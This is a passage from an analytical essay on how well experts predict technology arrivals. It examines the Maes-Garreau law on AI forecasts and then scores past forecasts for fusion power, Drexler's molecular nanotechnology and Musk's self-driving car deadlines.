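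Hope of escaping death is an unlikely explanation for these figures, because few people look forward to machines beyond human control. The other significant correlation with age (−0.13) was for a major rise in unemployment, which few people hope for either. Older respondents also scored lower on knowledge of AI (−0.31), which may have affected the dates they gave.

Kelly also quotes Maes's idea that women may feel less desire for immortality in silicon because pregnancy and birth already give them a more biological way to copy themselves. If so, men would be more likely to predict early dates. The Swedish survey found no significant relation between gender and any of its dates, although none of its questions was about uploading.

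Other factors have moved AI researchers' forecasts much more than a wish to survive plausibly could. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which gave 2047 as the date for machines better than people at every task. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The forecast moved by thirteen years while researchers' own remaining lifetimes hardly changed. Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied, and those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected such machines 11 years sooner than the others did.

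The form of the question had an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a probability, such as 50 per cent, and asked how many years it would take to reach it. They gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A 50-year-old who expects to live to 80 would therefore fit the weak version if they gave the first group's typical answer, but the second group's would put the breakthrough after their death.

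Years of experience are a rough substitute for age. In the 2022 survey, researchers' experience had almost no relation to the dates they predicted. More experienced researchers tended to give slightly later dates, the opposite of what would be expected if the strong version were true.

### Uploading rather than AI

AI Impacts offers a good defense of the Maes-Garreau law. If people choose early dates because they hope to escape death, the effect should appear mainly in forecasts of events that could save them, such as uploading or the Singularity. Maes looked at predictions of uploading and Kelly at predictions of the Singularity, but the later tests used predictions of human-level AI, which would not directly save anyone.

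Armstrong and Sotala therefore did not refute what Maes reportedly found. But the law still has little support, because the only data about the right kind of event are Maes's, which are lost, and Kelly's, in which half the predictors would die before their predicted dates even if they all lived to 100.

The reply also applies to some forecasters more than others. People who think, as Maes's colleagues did, that a superhuman AI would soon make uploading possible have about as much reason to hope for early AI as for early uploading. Kelly doubted this connection, arguing in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that human selves may not be very portable and that superintelligence alone may not be enough to overcome bodily death quickly. Someone with these doubts gains much less from early AI. A test that combines both kinds of forecaster could miss a real effect among those who expect AI to lead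 to uploading.

The Swedish survey also asked about major medical breakthroughs. Older people have the most to gain from an early cure, but the correlation between age and predicted time was only −0.07 and not significant. This is weak evidence about how people predict life-saving technology, since a medical breakthrough might not save any particular respondent's life.

A proper test would have people of known ages predict when two technologies will arrive, one that might save their own lives and another of similar difficulty that would not. Mind uploading and a human settlement on Mars might work. Participants would also say whether they want to be uploaded. If the hope of being saved affects predictions, older people who want uploading should predict it unusually early compared with the settlement, and older people who don't want it should not. Comparing two predictions from the same person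 would largely cancel out any general optimism about technology.

Asking the same forecasters again ten years later would also help. Someone who ties the date to his own death will name roughly the same year as before, but someone who always says "twenty years" will name a date ten years later than before.

The Forecasting Research Institute already has a panel that could provide some of the data on this question. It has asked the panel when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the panel's forecasts of how AI might lengthen people's lives, including a possible ten-year jump in life expectancy. Breaking down both sets of answers by the forecasters' ages would be a start.

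Even a clear link with age would not prove that people were hoping to escape death. Kelly suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they place whatever they can imagine before then. Someone with no wish to be uploaded would then predict the same dates.

AI Impacts treats the law's apparent failure as evidence that wishful thinking in general does not strongly influence AI forecasts. But the tests covered only the wish to survive. Insiders may also predict early dates because they hope for funding, customers or fame, and comparing predicted dates with forecasters' ages would not detect those motives.

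## Fusion power

In fusion, the process that powers the sun, light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to merge and release energy. Physicists have tried to build a fusion power station since the early 1950s, and according to an old joke they are always thirty years from success. Their forecasts are better documented than those about human-level AI, because governments paid for most of the research and wanted schedules and budgets. We can use those documents to test a common excuse for missed dates, that the money never came.

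A fusion forecast can refer to any of several events, some of them decades apart. Researchers must first heat the fuel, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, to about 100 million degrees Celsius. They must then confine the resulting plasma, a gas of charged particles, densely enough and long enough for many nuclei to merge. Magnetic fusion confines it with magnetic fields, most often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial fusion uses lasers or particle beams to crush a tiny fuel pellet so that nuclei merge before it flies apart. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, defines scientific breakeven as the point where the reactions release as much energy as it took to create the conditions for them. Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000) states that an operating reactor must produce over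 ten times the power used to heat its plasma. Engineers then have to build a demonstration plant that generates electricity reliably, and finally a company has to sell that electricity at a competitive price.

### Early dates

Between 1951 and about 1958, researchers thought confining the plasma would be fairly simple, and some predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. The plasma turned out to be very hard to confine, and GAO describes the following decade as one of pessimism.

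David Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more hopeful by February 1968. He told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. Temming reprints the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. Rose's estimates implied fusion power on the grid between 1993 and 2003, but the magazine's headline, "Power within 30 years", left out the five years before full-scale development.

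Rose predicted the first step fairly well. Adjusted for inflation, US spending on magnetic fusion more than doubled between 1973 and 1975, and by 1977 it was over six times its 1968 level. He did badly on the second step, because no fusion plant supplies the grid in 2026 and even the latest year in his range was therefore at least 23 years too early.

### Five schedules for one reactor

The most detailed forecast came from the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran American fusion research in the mid-1970s. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) estimated when a demonstration reactor could operate. The agency's planners knew that the date depended on physics and engineering, but also on how badly the country wanted fusion and how much it would pay. Since others would decide the funding, they drew up five schedules, which they called "Logics".

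| Path | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it operates (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Might never be built | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | Late 1990s (reference date 1998) | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

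The three middle paths cost nearly the same in total, and the faster ones were slightly cheaper because they had fewer years of running costs. Only the crash programme cost a lot more. The planners evidently thought that a demonstration reactor had a roughly fixed price and that the country could choose how quickly to pay it.

The aggressive path was the most detailed. A large tokamak at Princeton, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, would start up in 1981 and burn deuterium and tritium. A bigger machine would follow in the mid-1980s, then an experimental reactor producing net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Annual spending would peak at just over $1 billion in 1995.

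The date also depended on results. Officials were to review the tokamak in 1979 and rate its physics and engineering good, fair or poor. Even with full funding from Congress, 1998 was the middle of a range. On the same aggressive path, good results would bring the reactor forward to 1995 and disappointing ones would delay it to 2005. If the physics was poor, the schedule called for a reassessment in 1982 and gave no date for the reactor.

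The administration chose a slower pace, and officials told Congress in 1976 that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. A congressional committee called this delay unacceptable and added money. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target, but it never appropriated the funds to meet it. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recalls that President Carter signed the law just as the energy crisis was ending. Fusion budgets fell for most of the next two decades.

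Rowberg lists what Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion each year. Converted to 1978 dollars, the sums compare with the aggressive path as follows.

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1982 | 755 | 322 | 43% |
| 1986 | 794 | 231 | 29% |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 | 23% |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 | 16% |
| 1998 | 654 | 99 | 15% |
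| All years, 1978–98 | 15,514 | about 4,540 | 29% |

From 1980 onwards, funding also fell short of the moderately expanding path, which was meant to produce a reactor early in the 21st century. Congress spent an average of about $216 million a year. At that rate, spending $15.5 billion would have taken 72 years, which puts the demonstration reactor at about 2050.

### Does the missing money excuse the missed date?

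Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, thinks a lack of funding largely explains why the plan missed its 1998 date. He notes that the United States never built a major new machine to follow the one at Princeton, although the plan called for several. Dean has an obvious interest in this argument, but the record supports his central point. The plan made its date conditional on a specific budget for every year, and Congress provided less than a third of the money. The 1998 date therefore no longer applied, and it is unfair to count it among fusion's failed predictions, as people often do.

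However, a forecast whose conditions were never met is not evidence of good judgment either. Nobody knows whether $15.5 billion would have produced a working reactor by 1998, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

The planners' estimate of the price was unstable. Under the aggressive path, about $14 billion of the total remained to be spent from 1981 onwards. In 1979, the Department of Energy, which had taken over the programme, told Congress that a demonstration plant could be ready by 2000 for $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, or about $9 billion in 1978 dollars. The estimate had fallen by over a third in three years, although nobody had yet reached breakeven. An estimate that changed this much before construction could also have risen once engineers started building.

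The schedule also assumed adequate technical progress at every stage. This is sensible in a plan, since no one should build the next machine if the last one fails. It makes the schedule less useful as a forecast, because the main uncertainty about fusion was the physics. A prediction of 1998 that depends on good results as well as funding is a much weaker claim about the technology than one that depends on funding alone.

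The best evidence comes from nearer milestones, which did receive the money. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, told Congress that it could prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980 with adequate funding. Congress gave the commission more than it had asked for. Between 1971 and 1980 the annual appropriation rose almost sixfold after inflation. GAO calculates that funding for all fusion research over the six years to 1979 was nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years.

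In 1973 officials said that they were slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. They still expected this in 1975, but by 1979 they were predicting the mid-1980s. The date had moved back by roughly a year for every year that passed, even though funding grew faster in this period than at any other time in the programme's history. By the end of the century, the best tokamaks had produced about 0.6 times the power used to heat their plasma.

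This test is imperfect because nobody had said how much money would be adequate. Large machines also take years to build, and Congress approved the one at Princeton only in the mid-1970s. Dean says that it and two similar machines, in England and Japan, eventually came close to breakeven. Still, the researchers knew how long construction took when they made their forecasts. A shortage of money explains much of the delay in building a power plant, but it can't explain why forecasts of breakeven slipped while the budget was multiplying.

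### Pellet ignition, a forecast that can be scored

The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached one of these milestones on 5 December 2022, when it delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to a fuel pellet and got about 3 megajoules back. This was both breakeven, as measured at the target, and ignition, in which the fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to spread the burn. It was still a long way from a power station, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot.

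Since the event has happened, its forecasts have signed errors.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date given | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, by Atomic Energy Commission officials | Breakeven | 1978 | +44 years |
| 1979, by Department of Energy officials | Breakeven | 1984–88 | +34 to +38 years |
| 1990, by a government advisory committee | Ignition | About 2000 | +22 years |
| 2004, the facility's aim as given by Dean | Ignition | About 2010 | +12 years |

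The errors shrink partly because the later forecasts covered shorter periods, so it is fairer to compare the actual wait with the predicted one. The wait was 32 years from the 1990 committee's forecast of about ten, and 18 years from the 2004 forecast of about six. Both waits were roughly three times as long as predicted, even though the machine was already under construction by the later forecast.

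The 1990 forecast also depended on an early upgrade of Livermore's existing laser, Nova, to about one megajoule, and the laboratory eventually needed a new machine with twice that energy. Lack of money is a poor explanation for missing the 2004 date, because the inertial fusion budget was then at a high point and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programme was paying for the multibillion-dollar facility. Engineers finished it in 2009, and researchers then needed another 13 years to ignite a pellet.

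### How the date of the first plant moved

The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) also gave dates for electricity, proposing at least one working demonstration plant by 2025 and at least one commercial plant by 2040. The proposal was conditional on total fusion funding, including the military programme, rising to about $1 billion a year within seven years. The committee's members included retired directors of the Livermore and Princeton laboratories, professors of physics and engineering, and people from industry.

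That condition also failed. Congress cut funding for magnetic fusion from $373 million in 1995 to $233 million in 1997, closed the Princeton machine, and withdrew for several years from ITER, an international project to build a much larger tokamak. The demonstration date of 2025 has passed without a plant, but the prediction, like the one for 1998, does not count as wrong because its condition was not met.

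The two conditional forecasts can still be compared. In 1976, the aggressive path was expected to produce a demonstration reactor in 22 years. In 1990, the committee expected its plan to take 35. The committee assumed less money per year, which explains some of the difference. But the expected time, given government support, had also grown as researchers learned more about the problem.

For a review published in 2023, three researchers collected 45 papers, reports and articles from 1985 to 2022 that said how many years away fusion was, and fitted curves to the answers. They concluded that thirty years earlier, fusion was said to be 19.3 years away; twenty years earlier, 28.3 years; ten years earlier, 27.8 years; and at the time of writing, 17.8 years.

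| Year | Years away | Implied date | Slippage since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | – |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 19 years |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 9.5 years |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | None |

The expected date for fusion power slipped fastest between 1993 and 2003, by almost two years for every year that passed, while American budgets collapsed and ITER stalled. It slipped by about a year per year over the next decade, as in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away, and stopped moving after 2013.

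The paper also fits straight lines to the whole period, which show the expected wait for fusion shortening by 2.5 years per decade for one kind of plant and 4.3 for the other. It treats this as proof that fusion is not always thirty years away. That is literally true, but the wait would have shortened by ten years per decade if researchers had named a date and stuck to it. On the straight lines, the expected dates therefore slipped by 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade, more than half of the time that passed.

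The review is inconsistent about which slope belongs to which plant. It first gives −0.43 years per year for the first plant to supply electricity and −0.25 for the first commercial plant. The next sentence swaps them, so that the first plant gets closer by 2.5 years per decade and the commercial plant by 4.3. One sentence must be wrong, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, because both rates are well below ten years per decade.

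The recent halt deserves some caution. The literature search was broad but not systematic, and figures that a paper merely quoted from someone else counted as that paper's own expectation, so even a repetition of the old joke could have entered the data. The four figures also come from a flexible curve, which is least reliable at its ends, where the 1993 and 2023 figures lie. The 1993 figure implies a plant in 2012, which looks too optimistic for at least some insiders, since the advisory committee had named 2025 only three years earlier. If the date expected in 1993 was actually later than 2012, the slippage of the 1990s was smaller.

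### The companies' dates

Private companies now make many of the predictions about when fusion power will arrive. The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) covers 53 of these companies, up from 23 in 2021, and states in its foreword that fusion is no longer a dream forever "20 years from now". Companies have already missed some of their deadlines.

Helion Energy, an American company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, set the earliest target dates. It said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It also agreed to supply Microsoft from a commercial plant called Orion, which was to start producing electricity by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company had changed both goals. Polaris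 is now meant only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which requires converting some fusion energy into electricity but not producing a surplus. The company's website says that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028" but doesn't define initial operations. An executive said last summer that the plant would not reach full power in 2028, and full power is now due in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

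Helion explained that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but the term is in common use, and its replacement is a much easier target. Slippage is harder to see when a forecaster changes the event as well as the date. If Orion sends a little power to the grid in December 2028, Helion could say that it began operations on time, even though it missed its original target of a prototype that produced net electricity in 2024. Helion has raised about $1.5 billion, so it cannot easily blame the delay on a lack of funds.

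Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has been more cautious. It plans to start operating its first power plant, near Richmond, Virginia, in the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy electricity from the company. ITER, an experiment that will not sell electricity, has slipped furthest among the large projects. In 2018 its managers planned to switch the machine on in 2025. In 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034, with a more complete machine than first planned, and scheduled full operation with deuterium and tritium for 2039.

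The Fusion Industry Association also asks companies when the first fusion plant, whoever builds it, will deliver electricity to the grid. In 2023, 88 per cent of 40 respondents expected this by the end of the 2030s (Holland, *The Global Fusion Industry*). The share fell to 84 per cent of 45 respondents in 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, 2025) and 71 per cent in 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). Because the deadline is fixed, the falling share suggests that expected dates are moving later.

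However, the industry association says the timeline has not changed, according to Enlit (2026). Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) says that confidence has grown since 2021, when just over two-thirds of companies expected fusion power in the 2030s. But only another 20 per cent of companies in 2021 chose a later decade. If the rest expected it before 2030, about 80 per cent expected it by the end of the 2030s, a larger share than in 2026.

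The decline may not mean that anyone has changed their mind. The question was worded the same way in 2023 and 2025, with answer bands that ran to 2040, but the 2026 results refer more loosely to "commercial electricity" and to delivery "by the 2030s". The respondents have also changed. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports six new entrants and three withdrawals since 2025, and eight of the companies surveyed in 2025 had skipped this question. If all 56 companies answered in 2026, about 16 did not expect grid power by the end of the 2030s, compared with seven the year before. The nine extra doubters could all be new entrants or companies that had previously skipped the question.

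The companies' dates also depend on funding. In 2025 the median company said it needed about $700 million more to build its first plant. Together the companies needed over $77 billion, eight times what the whole industry had raised. Few can expect to raise all they need, so many of their dates will probably be void, like those of 1976 and 1990.

Fusion companies seem to be more optimistic about their own timelines than about the field's. In the 2025 survey, 28 companies expected to deliver their own power to the grid between 2030 and 2035, but only 24 of the 45 that answered a general question about the field thought any fusion plant in the world would do so by 2035. Unless some of the 28 skipped the general question, at least four companies expected to deliver power earlier than their own forecast for the world's first plant. Companies probably give their target when asked about themselves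 and something closer to a forecast when asked about the field.

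## Molecular nanotechnology

Unlike fusion researchers, the people who predicted molecular nanotechnology had few large machines and little public funding. They hoped to manufacture objects from individual molecules, an idea K. Eric Drexler made famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT at the time, and his predictions of when the technology would arrive are the best documented.

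Drexler's central device was the assembler, a programmed machine smaller than a living cell that would build things by putting molecules in chosen places. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so they have little control over which part of a large molecule reacts. An assembler would hold the object under construction and bring reactive molecules, one at a time, to the exact spots where they should bond. Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which joins amino acids into a protein in the order set by a strand of RNA. But a ribosome can add only amino acids, and only at the end of a chain. An assembler would use many kinds of molecules, attach them anywhere, and make hard solids such as diamond. It could also make more assemblers, so a few could soon become billions.

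Nobody could build such a machine directly, so Drexler expected engineers to approach it in stages. They would learn to design proteins, use protein machines to build machines from tougher materials, and use those to build assemblers.

### An easier thing with the same name

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for extremely precise machining. Drexler used it in the 1980s for what assemblers would do. Others soon applied it to almost anything measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Drexler complained in an interview in Eisenhart's *Nanotechnology* (1992) that the term had become a buzzword. He began to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

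Chipmakers use large machines to make ever smaller features on silicon, whereas an assembler would build upwards from molecules. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject around 2015, it also counted carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology, but neither can manufacture large objects to a programmed design. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, blamed scientists and engineers for much of the confusion between the two fields, because they used the same name for one that might improve the world and another that might remake or destroy it.

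The shared name may have affected funding. The New Atlantis (2004), the journal Keiper edited, argued that American politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in products such as stain-free trousers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop the kind of manufacturing Drexler envisioned.

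Scoring also depends on what a forecaster meant by "nanotechnology". Someone who said in 1992 that it would be an industry by 2007 could claim to have been right, unless they meant assemblers.

### Drexler's dates

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that these developments would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036, and within the expected lifetimes of "ourselves or our families". Few forecasts fit the Maes-Garreau law so openly. He imagined a thirty-year-old, roughly his own age, who could expect to live well into the 2030s even without medical advances. He thought medicine would probably keep this person alive until machines could repair ageing cells. But he also argued that doctors could already preserve people who died too soon until such machines could revive them, so his hope for his own survival didn't depend on an early date.

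Drexler called his dates guesses, and their forty-year range committed him to very little. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book he co-wrote, describes the timetable as unpredictable.

He was more specific in June 1992, when Senator Al Gore asked him at a hearing what to expect by 2010 if the field received the kind of support biotechnology had enjoyed for ten years. Drexler said he could calculate how molecular machines would behave but not how fast a research programme would advance. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he then gave his usual answer, that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, which implies 2007. That wording is weaker than a median estimate, and Gore's question was conditional on funding. But Drexler presented 15 years as his usual answer, so he probably hadn't worked it out for the well-funded case.

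He explained the figure to Eisenhart the same year. The first tool would be an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a fine tip. A piece of protein on the tip would grip molecules. Laboratory researchers had told him that a crude version would take a few months. Turning it into a capable system and learning to build with it might take five years. It could then make machines with about a hundred moving parts, and over several more years those machines would make others. Another five years might bring advanced manufacturing. The steps added up to fifteen years, though he said he wouldn't place great confidence in the number.

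A total like this tends to come out too early even when the estimate for each step is reasonable. Suppose each of three five-year stages has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, and no stage can make up for a delay in another:

chance that all three finish on time = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Drexler was more accurate about an early step. In 1981 he argued that people could design new proteins, which many then thought impossible, and in 1988 a chemist at DuPont designed one from scratch. A year later, researchers at IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials. But the atoms stayed in place only at very low temperatures, and by Drexler's account the protein designers made little or no effort to produce building blocks for larger systems. Like David Rose in fusion, Drexler was roughly right about the next step but expected the last one much too early.

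Around 2015, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a group that studied the technology, told Open Philanthropy that it might arrive within a decade if there were substantial investment and agreement about how to proceed. By then Drexler preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing", which did not include a universal machine that could make any possible object. Ray Kurzweil had given 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology, according to an article from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

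| Forecaster | What was to arrive | Date | Signed error by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers and their effects across the world | 1996–2036 | Open until 2036 |
| Drexler, 1992 | Major, large-scale applications | 2007 | At least +19 years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | At least +1 year |
| Drexler and Phoenix, about 2015 | Atomically precise manufacturing, given investment and agreement | By about 2025 | Void if the conditions failed |

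In the 23 years between 1992 and 2015, Drexler's predicted date moved about 18 years later. The comparison is rough because the second forecast had explicit conditions and described a somewhat different technology. The same Foresight Institute article raises the possibility that the technology always appears to be about 20 years away. It reports progress towards very limited prototypes but no sign that anyone was close to the full device.

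The economist Robin Hanson guessed in *My Critique of Drexler* (2013) that the world had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance to molecular nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's book. At that pace, the rest would take another 63 to 243 years. Hanson admired Drexler's method of working out what physical laws allow engineers to build, but pointed out that it gives little indication of how soon they will build it.

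### An admirer turns sceptic

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, became the best-known critic of assemblers, but in the early 1990s he called himself a fan of Drexler and gave copies of Drexler's books to the university's governors. He hoped to make a pair of "nanofingers" from carbon tubes that could pick things up like chopsticks.

By 1997, a year after he won a Nobel Prize, Smalley saw two problems with such fingers, which he explained in an interview for Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. The fingers would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to place single atoms precisely, and the atoms would stick to them. He still thought an assembler might work with a catalyst or an enzyme at its fingertip. He said there was "no sensible way of telling right now" when the field would take off. Four years later, Smalley's Scientific American article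 *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* answered the question of how soon such robots would appear with "never". The signed error of that forecast can't be calculated unless somebody builds such a robot.

Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange. In Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler says he never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so need no separate fingers to hold them. The fingers Smalley ruled out look rather like the pair he had once wanted to make.

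Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Controlling all the atoms involved would take something like an enzyme, and known enzymes work in water. A machine that depends on water could not make steel or silicon crystals, and one that works without it would need chemistry that nobody had mastered. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would keep molecules apart until they reached the right place, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

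By the end, the dispute had narrowed to how many useful reactions a machine could carry out reliably in this way. Smalley expected very few, while Drexler relied on his calculations. Neither gave a date or described an experiment that would settle the question. Smalley had earlier made the most useful remark about dates, which Drexler quoted against him. He said that when scientists call something possible, they are probably underestimating how long it will take, but when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. Drexler's own 2007 date was an underestimate of this kind.

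Official reviews didn't settle the question either. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, a 2006 report from the US National Academy of Sciences covered the subject in four pages. The reviewers identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but they didn't trust them to predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of real systems, and they recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying in a report that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But the report gave the idea only a couple of pages, and its criticism seems aimed more at Drexler's early assemblers than at his later factories.

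### Why no assembler has appeared

Assemblers may be impossible, but nobody has shown that they are. The molecular machines in cells work despite constant jostling from heat, but this does not prove that such machines can build hard materials without water. The scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible, with reservations. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that engineers could use soft, protein-like machines to develop hard ones, the step Drexler's route depends on.

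Molecular nanotechnology had little funding. The Foresight Institute, one of the few organisations devoted to it, had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, about a tenth of what the National Nanotechnology Initiative received in 2015 alone, would make the field significantly larger.

Lack of funding excuses Drexler's forecast less than it excuses the 1976 fusion plan, which named a budget for every year. Drexler gave no price for the whole programme. He told Eisenhart that the first instruments needed a few years and a few million dollars, well within the reach of venture capital, and that each step would bring a payoff. In 1986 he had called the arrival of assemblers almost inevitable, partly because every step would bring immediate rewards. He was therefore also predicting that the work would attract money, and that prediction failed too. Either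 investors missed a profitable opportunity for three decades, or the early steps were harder or less profitable than he thought.

Eisenhart reports that Japan's trade ministry announced $185 million for nanotechnology research in 1991, and that another Japanese agency was paying for projects to build complex structures atom by atom. No assembler came of this funding, but it is only a partial test because some of the money may have gone to nanotechnology in the broader sense.

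The evidence best supports the simplest explanation, that the dates were too early. The fifteen-year schedule left little time to recover from a failed step, and its first stage never led to the hundred-part machines that Drexler thought plausible by about 1997. A lack of funding probably lengthened the delay. Drexler blames slow progress on disagreement about whether the technology is feasible and how to develop it, while Jones attributes it mainly to the difficulty of the science. If Smalley was right, the predictions would have failed whatever dates they gave.

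### Whether Drexler was an insider

Drexler was an insider only in a loose sense. He had a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT, had written a technical book on the subject and led the institute that promoted it. But he told Eisenhart that he and his colleague Ralph Merkle did theoretical studies, not laboratory work. He does not seem to have been selling anything when he gave the 2007 date, since he disliked making such predictions and had travelled to the Senate at his own expense.

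Some scientists who worked with atoms and molecules were scornful. Calvin Quate, who helped invent the atomic force microscope, told a reporter that Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously. Drexler thought people were consulting the wrong experts. He said that asking chemists about molecular manufacturing was like asking someone who grew crystals for transistors in the 1950s to judge a chip with ten million transistors. This is a fair reply about what might eventually be possible, but a much weaker defence of his dates. Those depended on how quickly laboratories could learn to do new things with molecules, which laboratory scientists knew more about than he did.

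Drexler and Phoenix, both advocates, had the shortest timelines of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed. The other three were Moriarty, Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientist who advised Open Philanthropy. The gap may only reflect who chooses to become an advocate, just as selection may explain why AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

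## Self-driving cars

Driverless cars now exist, unlike fusion power stations and assemblers, for which every forecast that has come due was either too early or void. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026. Forecasts of driverless cars could therefore have been too late as well as too early, and for some of them we now know the size and direction of the error.

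How wrong a prediction was depends on what the forecaster meant by a self-driving car. Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or assisted driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver may have to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a mapped area and nobody inside has to be ready to take over, but it keeps to certain streets and may stop working in bad weather. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a human could drive. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), no company claims to have reached Level 5.

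### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted a date for self-driving nearly every year for more than a decade. The table shows one public statement from each year.

| When and where | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014, interview | Autopilot can handle 90% of miles, including highways | 2015 | Partly met: highway Autopilot came out in October 2015 |
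| December 2015, *Fortune* interview | Complete autonomy | 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016, call with reporters | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | 2017 | Missed |
| April 2017, TED talk | Drivers can sleep at the wheel | 2019 | Missed |
| November 2018, podcast | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019, Tesla investor event | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
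| July 2020, AI conference | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021, earnings call | The car drives itself more reliably than a person | 2021 | Missed |
| April 2022, TED interview | Cameras and software match or exceed human drivers | 2022 | Missed |
| July 2023, AI conference | Full self-driving, at Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024, product launch | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Missed: began in Texas in January 2026, in Tesla's own taxis only |
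| July 2025, earnings call | Driverless taxis for half the US population | 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Driverless cars in dozens of major cities | 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas by November |

In December 2015, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a car that needs no supervision in 2017. By October 2024, he had moved the date to 2025.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for this. Musk named 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 in turn for roughly the same achievement. Suppose he had given each date only an even chance, knowing each time that the earlier ones had failed:

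chance of missing all five = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

He usually sounded much surer than that. In February 2019 he said he was certain that by the end of the year the car would be able to collect its owner from a car park and drive to any destination. If he had meant that each prediction was 90 per cent likely to come true, the chance of all five failing would be one in 100,000.

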